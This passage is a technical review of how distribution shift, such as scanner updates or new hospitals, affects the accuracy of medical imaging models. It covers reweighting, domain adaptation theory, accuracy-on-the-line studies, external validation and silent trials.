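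Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used these weights in cross-validation by multiplying each held-out loss by w(x) before averaging. Averaging over P multiplies each loss by p(x), which cancels the p(x) in the weight's denominator and leaves an average over Q. They proved that leaving out one example at a time gives an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q of models trained on n − 1 examples, the same guarantee that ordinary cross-validation has without a shift.

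The correction can greatly reduce test error. In one simulation, researchers fitted straight lines to a curve using 150 training points centred on 1, then tested the lines on points centred on 2. Choosing a setting of the fitting method by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation reduced it to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing the setting with the test data itself.

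This works only if three conditions hold: only the inputs shift, P covers Q, and the developer knows Q well enough to compute the weights. An unforeseen shift can violate all of them.

At release, the developer has no images from a future update and so cannot compute the weights. Reweighting becomes possible only once the shift has begun, which is too late for a prediction made during development.

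P must also contain every kind of image that occurs under Q. If new software produces images unlike any in the dataset, p(x) is zero for them, and there are no held-out mistakes to give more weight to. The estimate can also be unreliable when the dataset contains only a few similar images. If only two of the 100 images resemble the new ones, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the model got those two right.

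The condition that only the inputs shift is the hardest to check. In the scanner example, half of the developer's 100 images have no mark, and after the update none do. Weighting by the mark alone gives each unmarked image a weight of 2 and each marked image a weight of 0. The mark model classifies all 50 unmarked patients as healthy and is wrong about 5 of them, so the reweighted error estimate is still 10%, while the true error is 50%. The method fails because an unmarked patient used to have a 10% chance of disease and now has a 50% chance. Weights that also accounted for the lesion would raise the estimate to about 26%, assuming that marks and visible lesions occur independently among the sick and among the healthy.

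Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured this kind of failure on data from a music streaming service. Their model predicted which customers would cancel, and they estimated its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its predicted cancellations that are correct. When they simulated a change in the population by including more inactive customers, the estimate from reweighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they assumed no change. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers. The estimate from reweighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

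The data showed falling activity in both cases, but in one the customers had changed and in the other only the recording had. Castro and colleagues draw a similar distinction between population change and acquisition shift. A second method, which assumes that the recording has changed, had the opposite pattern in the streaming data, missing by 0.05 for the database fault and by 0.41 for the change in population. These are tabular data with artificial faults, so the errors may differ in size for mammograms.

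### When the images do not reveal the kind of shift

The reweighting failure is an instance of a general result. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who knows the exact distributions of labelled source data and unlabelled deployment images. They proved that this developer can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in deployment only if some assumption about the shift determines the chance of disease for each deployment image. Without such an assumption, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data.

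Two reasonable assumptions can disagree. Suppose, for example, that half of the patients in the source data are sick. A bright spot appears on the images of 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, and the model classifies everyone with a spot as sick. Its error rate is 20%. In deployment, the share of images with a spot rises from 60% to 84%.

One explanation is that prevalence has increased to 90% while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. The model then misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, for a total error of 12%. Another explanation is covariate shift, in which spots are more common but a patient with spots still has a 75% chance of disease. The error is then 23%. The unlabelled images rule out many other explanations, but they are identical in these two cases, so a method that uses them to estimate the error correctly in one case must get it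 wrong in the other.

### A bound with an unmeasurable term

If the error under Q cannot be estimated without assumptions, a developer might settle for an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for any model f in a chosen class, such as all networks of a given design. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

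The developer can estimate R_P(f) by cross-validation. The divergence term, ½d(P, Q), is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Estimating it requires images from both distributions but no labels, because it compares the models only with each other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single model h in the class can achieve.

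To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The error of f under Q is at most the error of h* under Q plus the rate at which f and h* disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

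In the scanner example, suppose the class contains only the mark model and the lesion model, and their mistakes are independent among the sick and among the healthy. The two models then disagree on 18% of images before the update and 50% after it, so ½d is 32 points. The lesion model is wrong on 10% of images both before and after the update, and these two error rates add up to a λ of 20 points. The bound for the mark model after the update is 10 + 32 + 20 = 62%, while its true error is 50%.

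A developer cannot measure the term λ without labels from Q, because λ contains R_Q(h). With unlabelled images from after the update, the developer could compute the other two terms, which add up to 42%. The true error is higher than 42%, so these two terms alone do not give an upper limit. To use the bound, the developer has to assume that some model in the class does well both before and after the shift.

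The bound is also often too loose to be useful. In the X-ray study, networks could tell one hospital's images from another's almost perfectly, which puts ½d close to its maximum of 100 points. The bound then allows any error rate, although the pneumonia networks kept much of their accuracy in Indiana.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined methods that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data. They proved that pure covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough.

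In one of their proofs, the source examples sit at odd-numbered positions along a line, and the deployment examples sit at the even-numbered positions between them. The positions are so close together that simple threshold models can hardly distinguish the two sets. All the source examples are healthy, while the deployment examples are either all healthy or all sick. No position occurs in both sets, so either case is consistent with an unchanged chance of disease at each position. Whatever model the method produces, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The two-distributions argument therefore holds even when the method has unlimited unlabelled deployment data. Medical images rarely repeat exactly, so a developer learns little about new images by assuming that identical ones keep the same meaning.

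The same paper constructs two tasks that look identical to the learner because they differ only in the labels of the deployment examples, which the learner doesn't have. Training on reweighted data reduces the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from nearly zero to 100% in the other.

Later work has looked for weaker requirements, with mixed results. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) assumes that some feature keeps its relationship to the label after the shift. In its simplest example, data points lie on a plane, and either the horizontal or the vertical position could be that feature. No amount of labelled source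 data and unlabelled deployment data can show which one it is, just as no amount could have shown whether the mark or the lesion would remain reliable.

### What the argument leaves open

Models do not necessarily fail when the distribution shifts. The argument shows that two outcomes are possible and that the developer's data cannot distinguish them, but not how likely either is. The update did not affect the lesion model, and two of the three elastography models improved after theirs. Zech and colleagues detected no fall in performance in two of their five comparisons between hospitals.

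Shifts in practice may also be much less harmful than the worst case. Across many models, accuracy before a shift is often correlated with accuracy after it. Garg and colleagues also proposed a method that estimates accuracy from how confident a model is on unlabelled deployment data. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. For example, it would miss the drop in accuracy if a mark model were equally confident with and without the mark.

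Knowledge from outside the data can help. A radiographer who knows that the scanner prints the mark can tell the developer to remove it. Splitting the data by hospital or scanner also uses outside knowledge, because somebody has to suspect that the hospital or scanner matters. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that an update will remove the mark can calculate an expected error of 12%, but cannot get the 5% from the folds.

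The most direct remedy is to label data from Q. If the clinic labelled 20 randomly chosen images after the update, a model with a 10% error would make about 2 mistakes and a model with a 50% error about 10, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The clinic would need more labels to detect a smaller difference, or if the disease were rare, as cancer is in a screening programme.

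## How well held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

A developer who has trained ten models usually releases the one with the best held-out score. The two-distributions argument shows that another of the ten can be more accurate after a shift, but not how often this happens. Models that are better on the old images might nearly always be better on the new ones too. Several research groups have tested this by training many models and measuring each one's accuracy before and after a shift, and their results conflict.

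### Three thousand models close to a line

The best-known evidence for relying on held-out accuracy comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models and multiple distribution shifts.

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying the type of model, its settings, the training time, the amount of data and the random seed. The types ranged from nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training images, to large neural networks.
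2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the source distribution P and on data from a shifted distribution Q.
3. Plot each model as one point, with its held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy after the shift on the vertical axis.

They also used the probit function to stretch both axes, because a percentage point matters more near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

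For many shifts, the points on these axes fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Data after the shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles | a new test set, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, photographs of everyday things | a new test set, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
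| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | photographs from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | photographs from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it less data moved the model along the line but not away from it. Under any of the first three shifts, the model with the best held-out accuracy would also have been close to the best after the shift.

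### The line does not give the size of the drop

Most models did worse after the shift, and how much worse depended on the shift. The line has the form

acc_Q(f) = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(acc_P(f)) + b),

where acc_P(f) and acc_Q(f) are the accuracies of model f before and after the shift, and a and b are the slope and offset of the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for several of the shifts they studied, this formula is right to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way.

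The developer doesn't know a and b in advance. Suppose two models score 90% and 95% on held-out data, and b is zero. If a is 0.7, their accuracies after the shift are 82% and 88%. If a is 0.3, they are 65% and 69%. The second model is better in both cases, but a hospital might accept 88% accuracy and refuse 69%.

Estimating a and b requires labelled images from after the shift. A developer who has those images can measure the released model on them directly, so the line is mainly useful for choosing between models. Miller and colleagues suggest that someone who has found a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts. The new line may have a different slope.

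Some methods, including the one that Garg and colleagues proposed, try to use unlabelled images to estimate accuracy after a shift. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared nine of them and found that most ranked performance well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts, a category that includes scanner updates.

In Scotland, the problem was Mia's recall rate rather than its accuracy. The rate tripled at a fixed threshold, and ranking models by accuracy would not have predicted that.

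### Why the points might line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which the line appears. Suppose that the images of sick patients form a cloud of points centred on μ, the images of healthy patients form one centred on −μ, and both clouds have the same spread σ in every direction. Half of the patients are sick. A linear classifier gives each feature of the image a weight, and the list of weights is a vector θ. Its accuracy is then

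acc_P = Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|)).

The shift moves the centre of the sick cloud to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the healthy cloud to the opposite point. It also multiplies the spread by γ. The new accuracy is

acc_Q = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)).

If the images have many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero compared with the length of θ. Dropping that term leaves

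Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_P).

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier, so all of them lie near one line. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square root of the number of features.

The proof depends on Δ being random with respect to the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A hospital's software update can have a similar effect by accident. In the scanner example, the update removed the mark, which the lesion model ignored but which was the only feature the mark model used.

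They also report exceptions to the result. When they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images. This fits the mathematical model, because that kind of noise widens the clouds without changing their shape. Changing the X-ray dose changes the noise in an image, so this exception may matter for mammography.

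The line was also less regular on a version of the wildlife dataset that divided the training and held-out images differently. There was no clear line on Camelyon17, the only medical dataset in the study, in which models decide whether a small patch from a microscope slide of lymph tissue contains tumour. The images after the shift come from a hospital not included in the training data, and they differ mostly because the hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Models with 95% held-out accuracy had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

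Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help either. Heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Of the datasets in the study, this one most resembles a change of medical equipment, and held-out accuracy was nearly useless for choosing a model on it.

### Ten identical training runs and a new camera

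D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in a system that checks photographs of the retina for retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it ten times on eye images from the United States and India. The runs differed only in the random numbers that set some of the starting weights.

The training images came from four types of camera. The researchers tested all ten models on 3,712 ordinary held-out images and on 287 images from a fifth type of camera, which none of the models had been trained on.

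The models' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on the ordinary held-out set. A smaller test set produces more spread by chance, so the researchers accounted for sample size when they compared the two standard deviations. The difference was still larger than chance would easily explain (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

They also compared the calibration of two of the models, meaning how often patients with a given score really have the disease. The two calibration curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras and clearly different for the fifth, so the held-out data did not reveal the difference. Calibration could matter more to a clinic than the AUC because the clinic applies its decision threshold to the score. With the same threshold, it could refer similar numbers of patients under either model on the old cameras but quite different numbers on the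 new one.

The experiment covers one new camera type and fewer than 300 photographs. It measures how much the models differ from each other, not how much accuracy the average model loses on a new camera.

A second medical experiment is less convincing. Ten models for classifying skin conditions, again differing only in random starting weights, varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether small samples could explain this in four skin types. Chance could explain the results for three of them. The fourth, with 798 images, had a p-value of 0.03, but four tests have roughly an 11% probability of producing at least one result that extreme by chance alone. The researchers call these results exploratory.

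The evidence from everyday photographs is stronger because it involves more models. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet with different seeds. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Held-out accuracy did not detectably correlate with accuracy on this corruption or any other they compared.

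The results were milder on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the standard network, which could be chance, and 0.47 for a larger one.

These findings are compatible with most of Miller and colleagues' lines. A line fitted to weak and strong models can have an R² of 0.99 without helping a developer choose between 50 models whose held-out accuracies differ by a tenth of a point. A developer can use held-out accuracy to discard a poor model, but the last few candidates are often nearly tied. Camelyon17 is a more serious problem because models that were tied before the shift ended up as much as 45 points apart.

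### When the better held-out score belongs to the worse model

Higher held-out accuracy can also go with lower accuracy after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17 using ten networks that others had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, then retrained that layer for one to ten passes over the data, using ten seeds for each number of passes. This gave 1,000 classifiers.

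Teney's team found that, within nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital as the number of passes varied. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, so to cover a wider range, the researchers also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point, then fell.

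A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-offs. Teney and colleagues showed how a study could miss them. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends disappeared, leaving only models with similar held-out accuracy and widely varying accuracy at the new hospital.

On Camelyon17, the trend became obvious only with a training method designed to produce unusual models, so most developers would see a weaker trend. But the team also found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five further datasets, using common training methods. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Stopping training on Waterbirds when held-out accuracy peaked gave a worse model for the shifted data than stopping at another time, but finding that better time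 required labels from after the shift.

Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. To fit a mislabelled image, a model has to use a detail unrelated to the true answer, and that detail may change after the shift. Larger datasets did not solve the problem and could make it worse, since the same error rate produces more mislabelled images.

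Newer vision-language models show a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct on mixtures of ordinary questions about images and misleading ones, in which a familiar association, such as an object's usual background, suggests the wrong answer. Training on a larger share of misleading questions improved accuracy on misleading associations that were not in the training set, but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. A developer who compared the models only on ordinary questions would therefore have chosen one that made more errors on misleading questions.

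### Benchmarks in which the old cues still work

Under many shifts, accuracy after the shift rises roughly in a straight line with held-out accuracy, which is surprising if misleading cues are a real danger. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern comes from the choice of test data. They consider most benchmarks for distribution shift misspecified, meaning that the benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would reduce the accuracy of models that rely on misleading cues.

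They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal whether a model relies on such cues. Salaudeen et al. state one such condition in words in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. After the shift, the cue's correlation with the label must either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have coloured red or green, meets this condition because the relation between colour and label reverses in the test set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses a version in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. A model that looks only at colour is right about that often in each set. Suppose another model looks only at shape and is right 75% of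 the time in all three sets. The colour model has the higher held-out accuracy, averaging 85% across the two training sets, but after the shift it is right only 10% of the time, while the shape model is still right 75% of the time.

A cue can weaken without reversing. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on held-out images but miss undiagnosed patients.

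Testing that model at a second hospital might not reveal the problem. If most of the X-rays there also come from treated patients, the tube is still a good clue, and the model's accuracy may hardly fall. If many models' accuracies at the two hospitals were plotted against each other, the points could then lie close to an upward line, even though some models detect collapsed lungs and others detect tubes. A well-specified test would use X-rays taken before treatment.

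Salaudeen and colleagues proved that, under the conditions they set out, the upward line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy after a shift disappears. They then examined leading benchmarks, including image datasets from the WILDS collection, and found that most still showed the line. They argue that a good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist misleading cues. For better test data, they suggest looking for events that change such cues naturally, such as a pandemic.

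The article from Stanford HAI goes further and recommends prioritizing benchmarks without the line. However, the line's absence is weaker evidence than its presence. If every well-specified benchmark lacks the line, a benchmark with the line must be misspecified, but one without it may still contain no misleading cue. For example, noise alone weakened the line in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

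An upward line can also hide failures on part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which the upward trend does not hold. They found such groups and report that the images in them have a recognisable theme. Such a search is likely to find some exceptions by chance, so the common theme is important evidence that the failures are real. For a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that improves on average but gets worse on images from one machine.

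The lines still describe the shifts in which researchers found them. The satellite and wildlife data came from real applications, so the results are some reassurance to anyone facing a similar shift. But Camelyon17 also came from real hospitals, and a hospital can't use the number of benchmarks that show the line to predict which benchmark its next software update will resemble.

### Checking whether the old cues still help

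The two sides disagree about how often the cues that helped a model on its source data still help after a shift. If they do, the model with the best held-out score will probably remain among the best. If some of them stop working or reverse, choosing models by held-out accuracy favors those that rely on the wrong cues. Whether the cues still help can differ between two updates to the same machine.

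Testing several models on labelled images from before and after a shift is the clearest way to find out how well held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after the shift. Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that can result.

| Pattern across the models | Their explanation | How the best held-out model does after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the shift rises with held-out accuracy | the shift is mild | among the best |
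| Held-out accuracies are similar, later ones vary | several cues worked equally well before, and only some still do | a matter of luck |
| All models do badly after the shift | the shift is severe | badly, like the rest |
| No clear pattern | as in the second row, but training also produced some weaker models | a matter of luck |
| Accuracy after the shift falls as held-out accuracy rises | the source data rewarded a cue that now misleads | worse than some models with lower held-out scores |

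The elastography study was a small test of this kind, since Cai and colleagues measured the same lumps with the old and the new software. The model with the best AUC under the old software was also the best under the new software, but the second and third changed places. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Without labels, a developer can still check how often models with similar held-out scores disagree on the new images. D'Amour and colleagues did this with their 50 ImageNet networks. On average, two networks disagreed on about 24.5% of ordinary test images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, counting only the kinds of object that both sets contain. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. On ObjectNet, that gives a minimum average error of about 25%.

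The actual error was 74%, so this minimum can be far below the true error. Low disagreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because all the models may rely on the same cue. For example, ten copies of the mark model would agree on every image after the update and still be wrong about every sick patient.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this more directly by changing only that cue and seeing whether the output changes. Painting over the scanner's mark on existing images would have shown that the mark model relied on it, before the update and without any new data, but only if somebody had already noticed the mark.

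## Tests built on shifts the developer can name

In most tests that go beyond a random split, someone names a way in which the deployment data could differ from the source data, then finds or makes test data that differ in that way. For example, a developer who suspects that hospitals differ can train a model on images from four hospitals and test it on images from a fifth.

### Holding out a hospital, a scanner or a year

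Suppose the developer's 100 mammograms come from five hospitals, 20 from each. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles them, so nearly every fold contains images from every hospital. In leave-one-domain-out validation, each domain (here, each hospital) is a fold. The developer trains on the 80 images from four hospitals, tests on the 20 from the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test set once.

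Grouped validation keeps all the images from one group on the same side of the split, as when a developer assigns whole patients to folds. Temporal validation splits the data by date, for example by training on images from before 2023 and testing on later ones.

These tests require a record of each image's hospital, machine and date, and enough domains to leave some out. Holding out hospitals misses any change that reaches all of them later. Temporal validation covers only changes that happened before data collection ended. In Grampian, a split at the date of an upgrade would have shown the jump in recalls, but only after the upgraded machines had produced images.

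These tests can give much worse results than a random split. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists a handwriting test whose balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers left out one language at a time. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 when researchers tested it on left-out groups. But a brain-scan model in the same review was slightly more accurate at a new hospital (98.2%, compared with 96.4%).

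*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends reporting results for each site, not just a pooled average. A model that is right 95% of the time at four hospitals and 60% at the fifth averages 88%, which would falsely reassure the fifth hospital.

### External validation in radiology

External validation tests the finished model on data from a source not used to develop it, usually another hospital. It mainly requires labelled images from that hospital. The main systematic evidence comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which collected 83 studies of 86 algorithms published between 2015 and early 2021.

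Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics associated with the size of the drop, so a reader can't use their results to predict which models will transfer well.

The studies covered different diseases, types of image and performance measures, and the external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones. Yu and colleagues also warn of publication bias. If developers tend not to publish poor external results, the typical drop is larger than the review suggests. Higher scores on external data also call for caution, because they may result from an unrepresentative dataset or from test information leaking into training.

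*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from 2022 to mid-2025 and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03. Specificity sometimes fell much further. In a group of older trauma patients, the specificity of one model for detecting neck fractures fell from 94% to 70%, while its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%). Only six studies met the review's criteria, too few to show whether newer models transfer better.

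Many developers skip external validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in 40 of 213 studies, and most of those 40 tested models across public benchmarks, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of the same benchmark, rather than at independent hospitals. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't guarantee a clinical test either. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, about half of the approved AI devices had a reported clinical performance study when they were approved, and for a quarter the documents stated that nobody had done one.

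### Four collections of chest X-rays

One successful external validation can be misleading. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. The collections are from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert), Maryland (ChestX-ray14) and Spain (PadChest). The networks had to recognise six labels: five conditions, including pneumonia and collapsed lung, and "no finding". The table gives the AUC of one network, ResNet101, averaged over the six labels.

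| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498 | 0.872 | 0.499 | 0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| PadChest | 0.601 | 0.562 | 0.817 | 0.943 |

When trained on MIMIC-CXR, this network did no better than guessing on two of the other collections. A developer who used only PadChest for external validation would have seen the AUC fall from 0.872 to 0.860, and could have concluded that the model works anywhere.

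Rafferty and Rajan also kept each network's decision thresholds fixed, as a hospital might. A ResNet50 network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 75.5% on held-out images from that collection. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity was 0.1%, so it flagged almost everything. (These two figures are from the paper's table, which fits the rest of the discussion. The running text swaps them.) The AUC was still 0.664, so the network kept some ability to rank patients.

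The researchers conclude that the loss depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network. The networks trained on PadChest and tested on ChestX-ray14 fit this conclusion, with AUCs all between 0.806 and 0.830, but those trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest ranged from 0.485 to 0.860. Each network was trained with only one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of that range comes from network design and how much from chance in training. PadChest also had only 48 images of collapsed lungs, about five of them in the test set, yet the result for that condition makes up a sixth of the average AUC.

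Some of the loss may come from differences in the labels rather than in the images. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and the method varied between collections, so the same X-ray could have received different labels in Boston and in Spain.

### Artificially altered images

A developer without images from another scanner can alter the images it has. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists recolouring, corruption, distortion and changes to patches of the image among the ways researchers simulate a shift. For example, a developer could add noise to mammograms to imitate a lower X-ray dose, then count how many of the model's decisions change.

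Such a stress test needs no new patients and usually no new labels, because the alteration doesn't change who has cancer. It can also isolate one cause, which a comparison between two hospitals can't do. But the alteration must leave the signs of disease visible. If a heavy blur erases a small lesion, no model could find it, and the failure would be weak evidence about robustness.

The test covers only the alterations that someone simulated. A model that performs well under ten levels of blur may still fail when an update sharpens the image. Real updates can also change several properties at once, and the developer may not know which. A developer who tested only obvious corruptions might have missed the slight change in sharpness that Mackenzie and colleagues attribute to the Grampian upgrade.

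### A silent trial of a kidney model

In a silent trial, the model runs on patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output, so it can't affect care. Because the trial samples the deployment distribution directly, it can reveal a shift that nobody has named.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto from August to December 2020. The model examines ultrasound images of young children with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will require surgery. Its predictions could spare other children invasive tests. The researchers had trained the model on data from 294 patients and set its threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity.

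| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body as extra inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images re-saved in the original format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests it gave almost every image the same score.

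Kwong and colleagues proposed three causes. The children in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment.

Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which don't. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 without retraining.

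The mix of ultrasound machines had also changed, although the researchers don't list this among the causes. Philips machines produced 60% of the original scans and 23% of those in the trial. The model apparently handled most of that change but not a new file format, which few people would have predicted.

The specificity recovered much less than the AUC, so the old threshold was still a poor fit for the new images. The original AUC of 0.90 may also have been an overestimate, because some children may have been in both the training and the test data. The researchers treated repeated scans of the same child as independent and described the split only as random.

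A silent trial needs a working connection to the clinic's data, enough patients, and time for the outcomes to arrive. It covers only the hospital and months in which it runs. The second silent trial included just one scan from a GE machine, so it can't show whether the model works on GE scans. Prospective tests seem rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found a registered prospective trial for only 34 of the devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025, though a hospital can run a silent trial without registering it.

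### The sample size is the number of sites

A test on 50,000 images from one new hospital measures the model's accuracy there very precisely. But for predicting how the model will do at the next hospital, the sample size is the number of hospitals tested, which is one.

Suppose a developer fixes a model, tests it at n sites and then sends it to one more. The sites are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that every ordering of the n + 1 results is equally likely. Each site then has the same chance of producing the worst result. If there are no ties, that chance is 1/(n + 1), and ties can only make it less likely that the new site is strictly worse than all the others. Therefore

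P(the next site is worse than all n tested sites) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

For five sites, the bound is 1/6, or about 17%. A million more images from the same five sites would not change it, and the developer would need 19 sites to lower it to 5%. The four chest X-ray collections contain more than 870,000 images, but the bound is 25% for a model trained on one collection and tested on the other three.

The bound doesn't limit how much worse the next site can be. It also requires the same model at every site, so it doesn't strictly apply to leave-one-domain-out validation, which trains a new model for each fold.

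The next site will run a later version of the vendor's software than any of the five tested sites did, so it is not exchangeable with them. The developer therefore cannot assume that each site is equally likely to be the worst. If the update makes the model fail, the next site will be worse than all the earlier ones, whether the developer tested five sites or 500. The five old sites may also install the update in the same month, and the model would then fail at all of them together.

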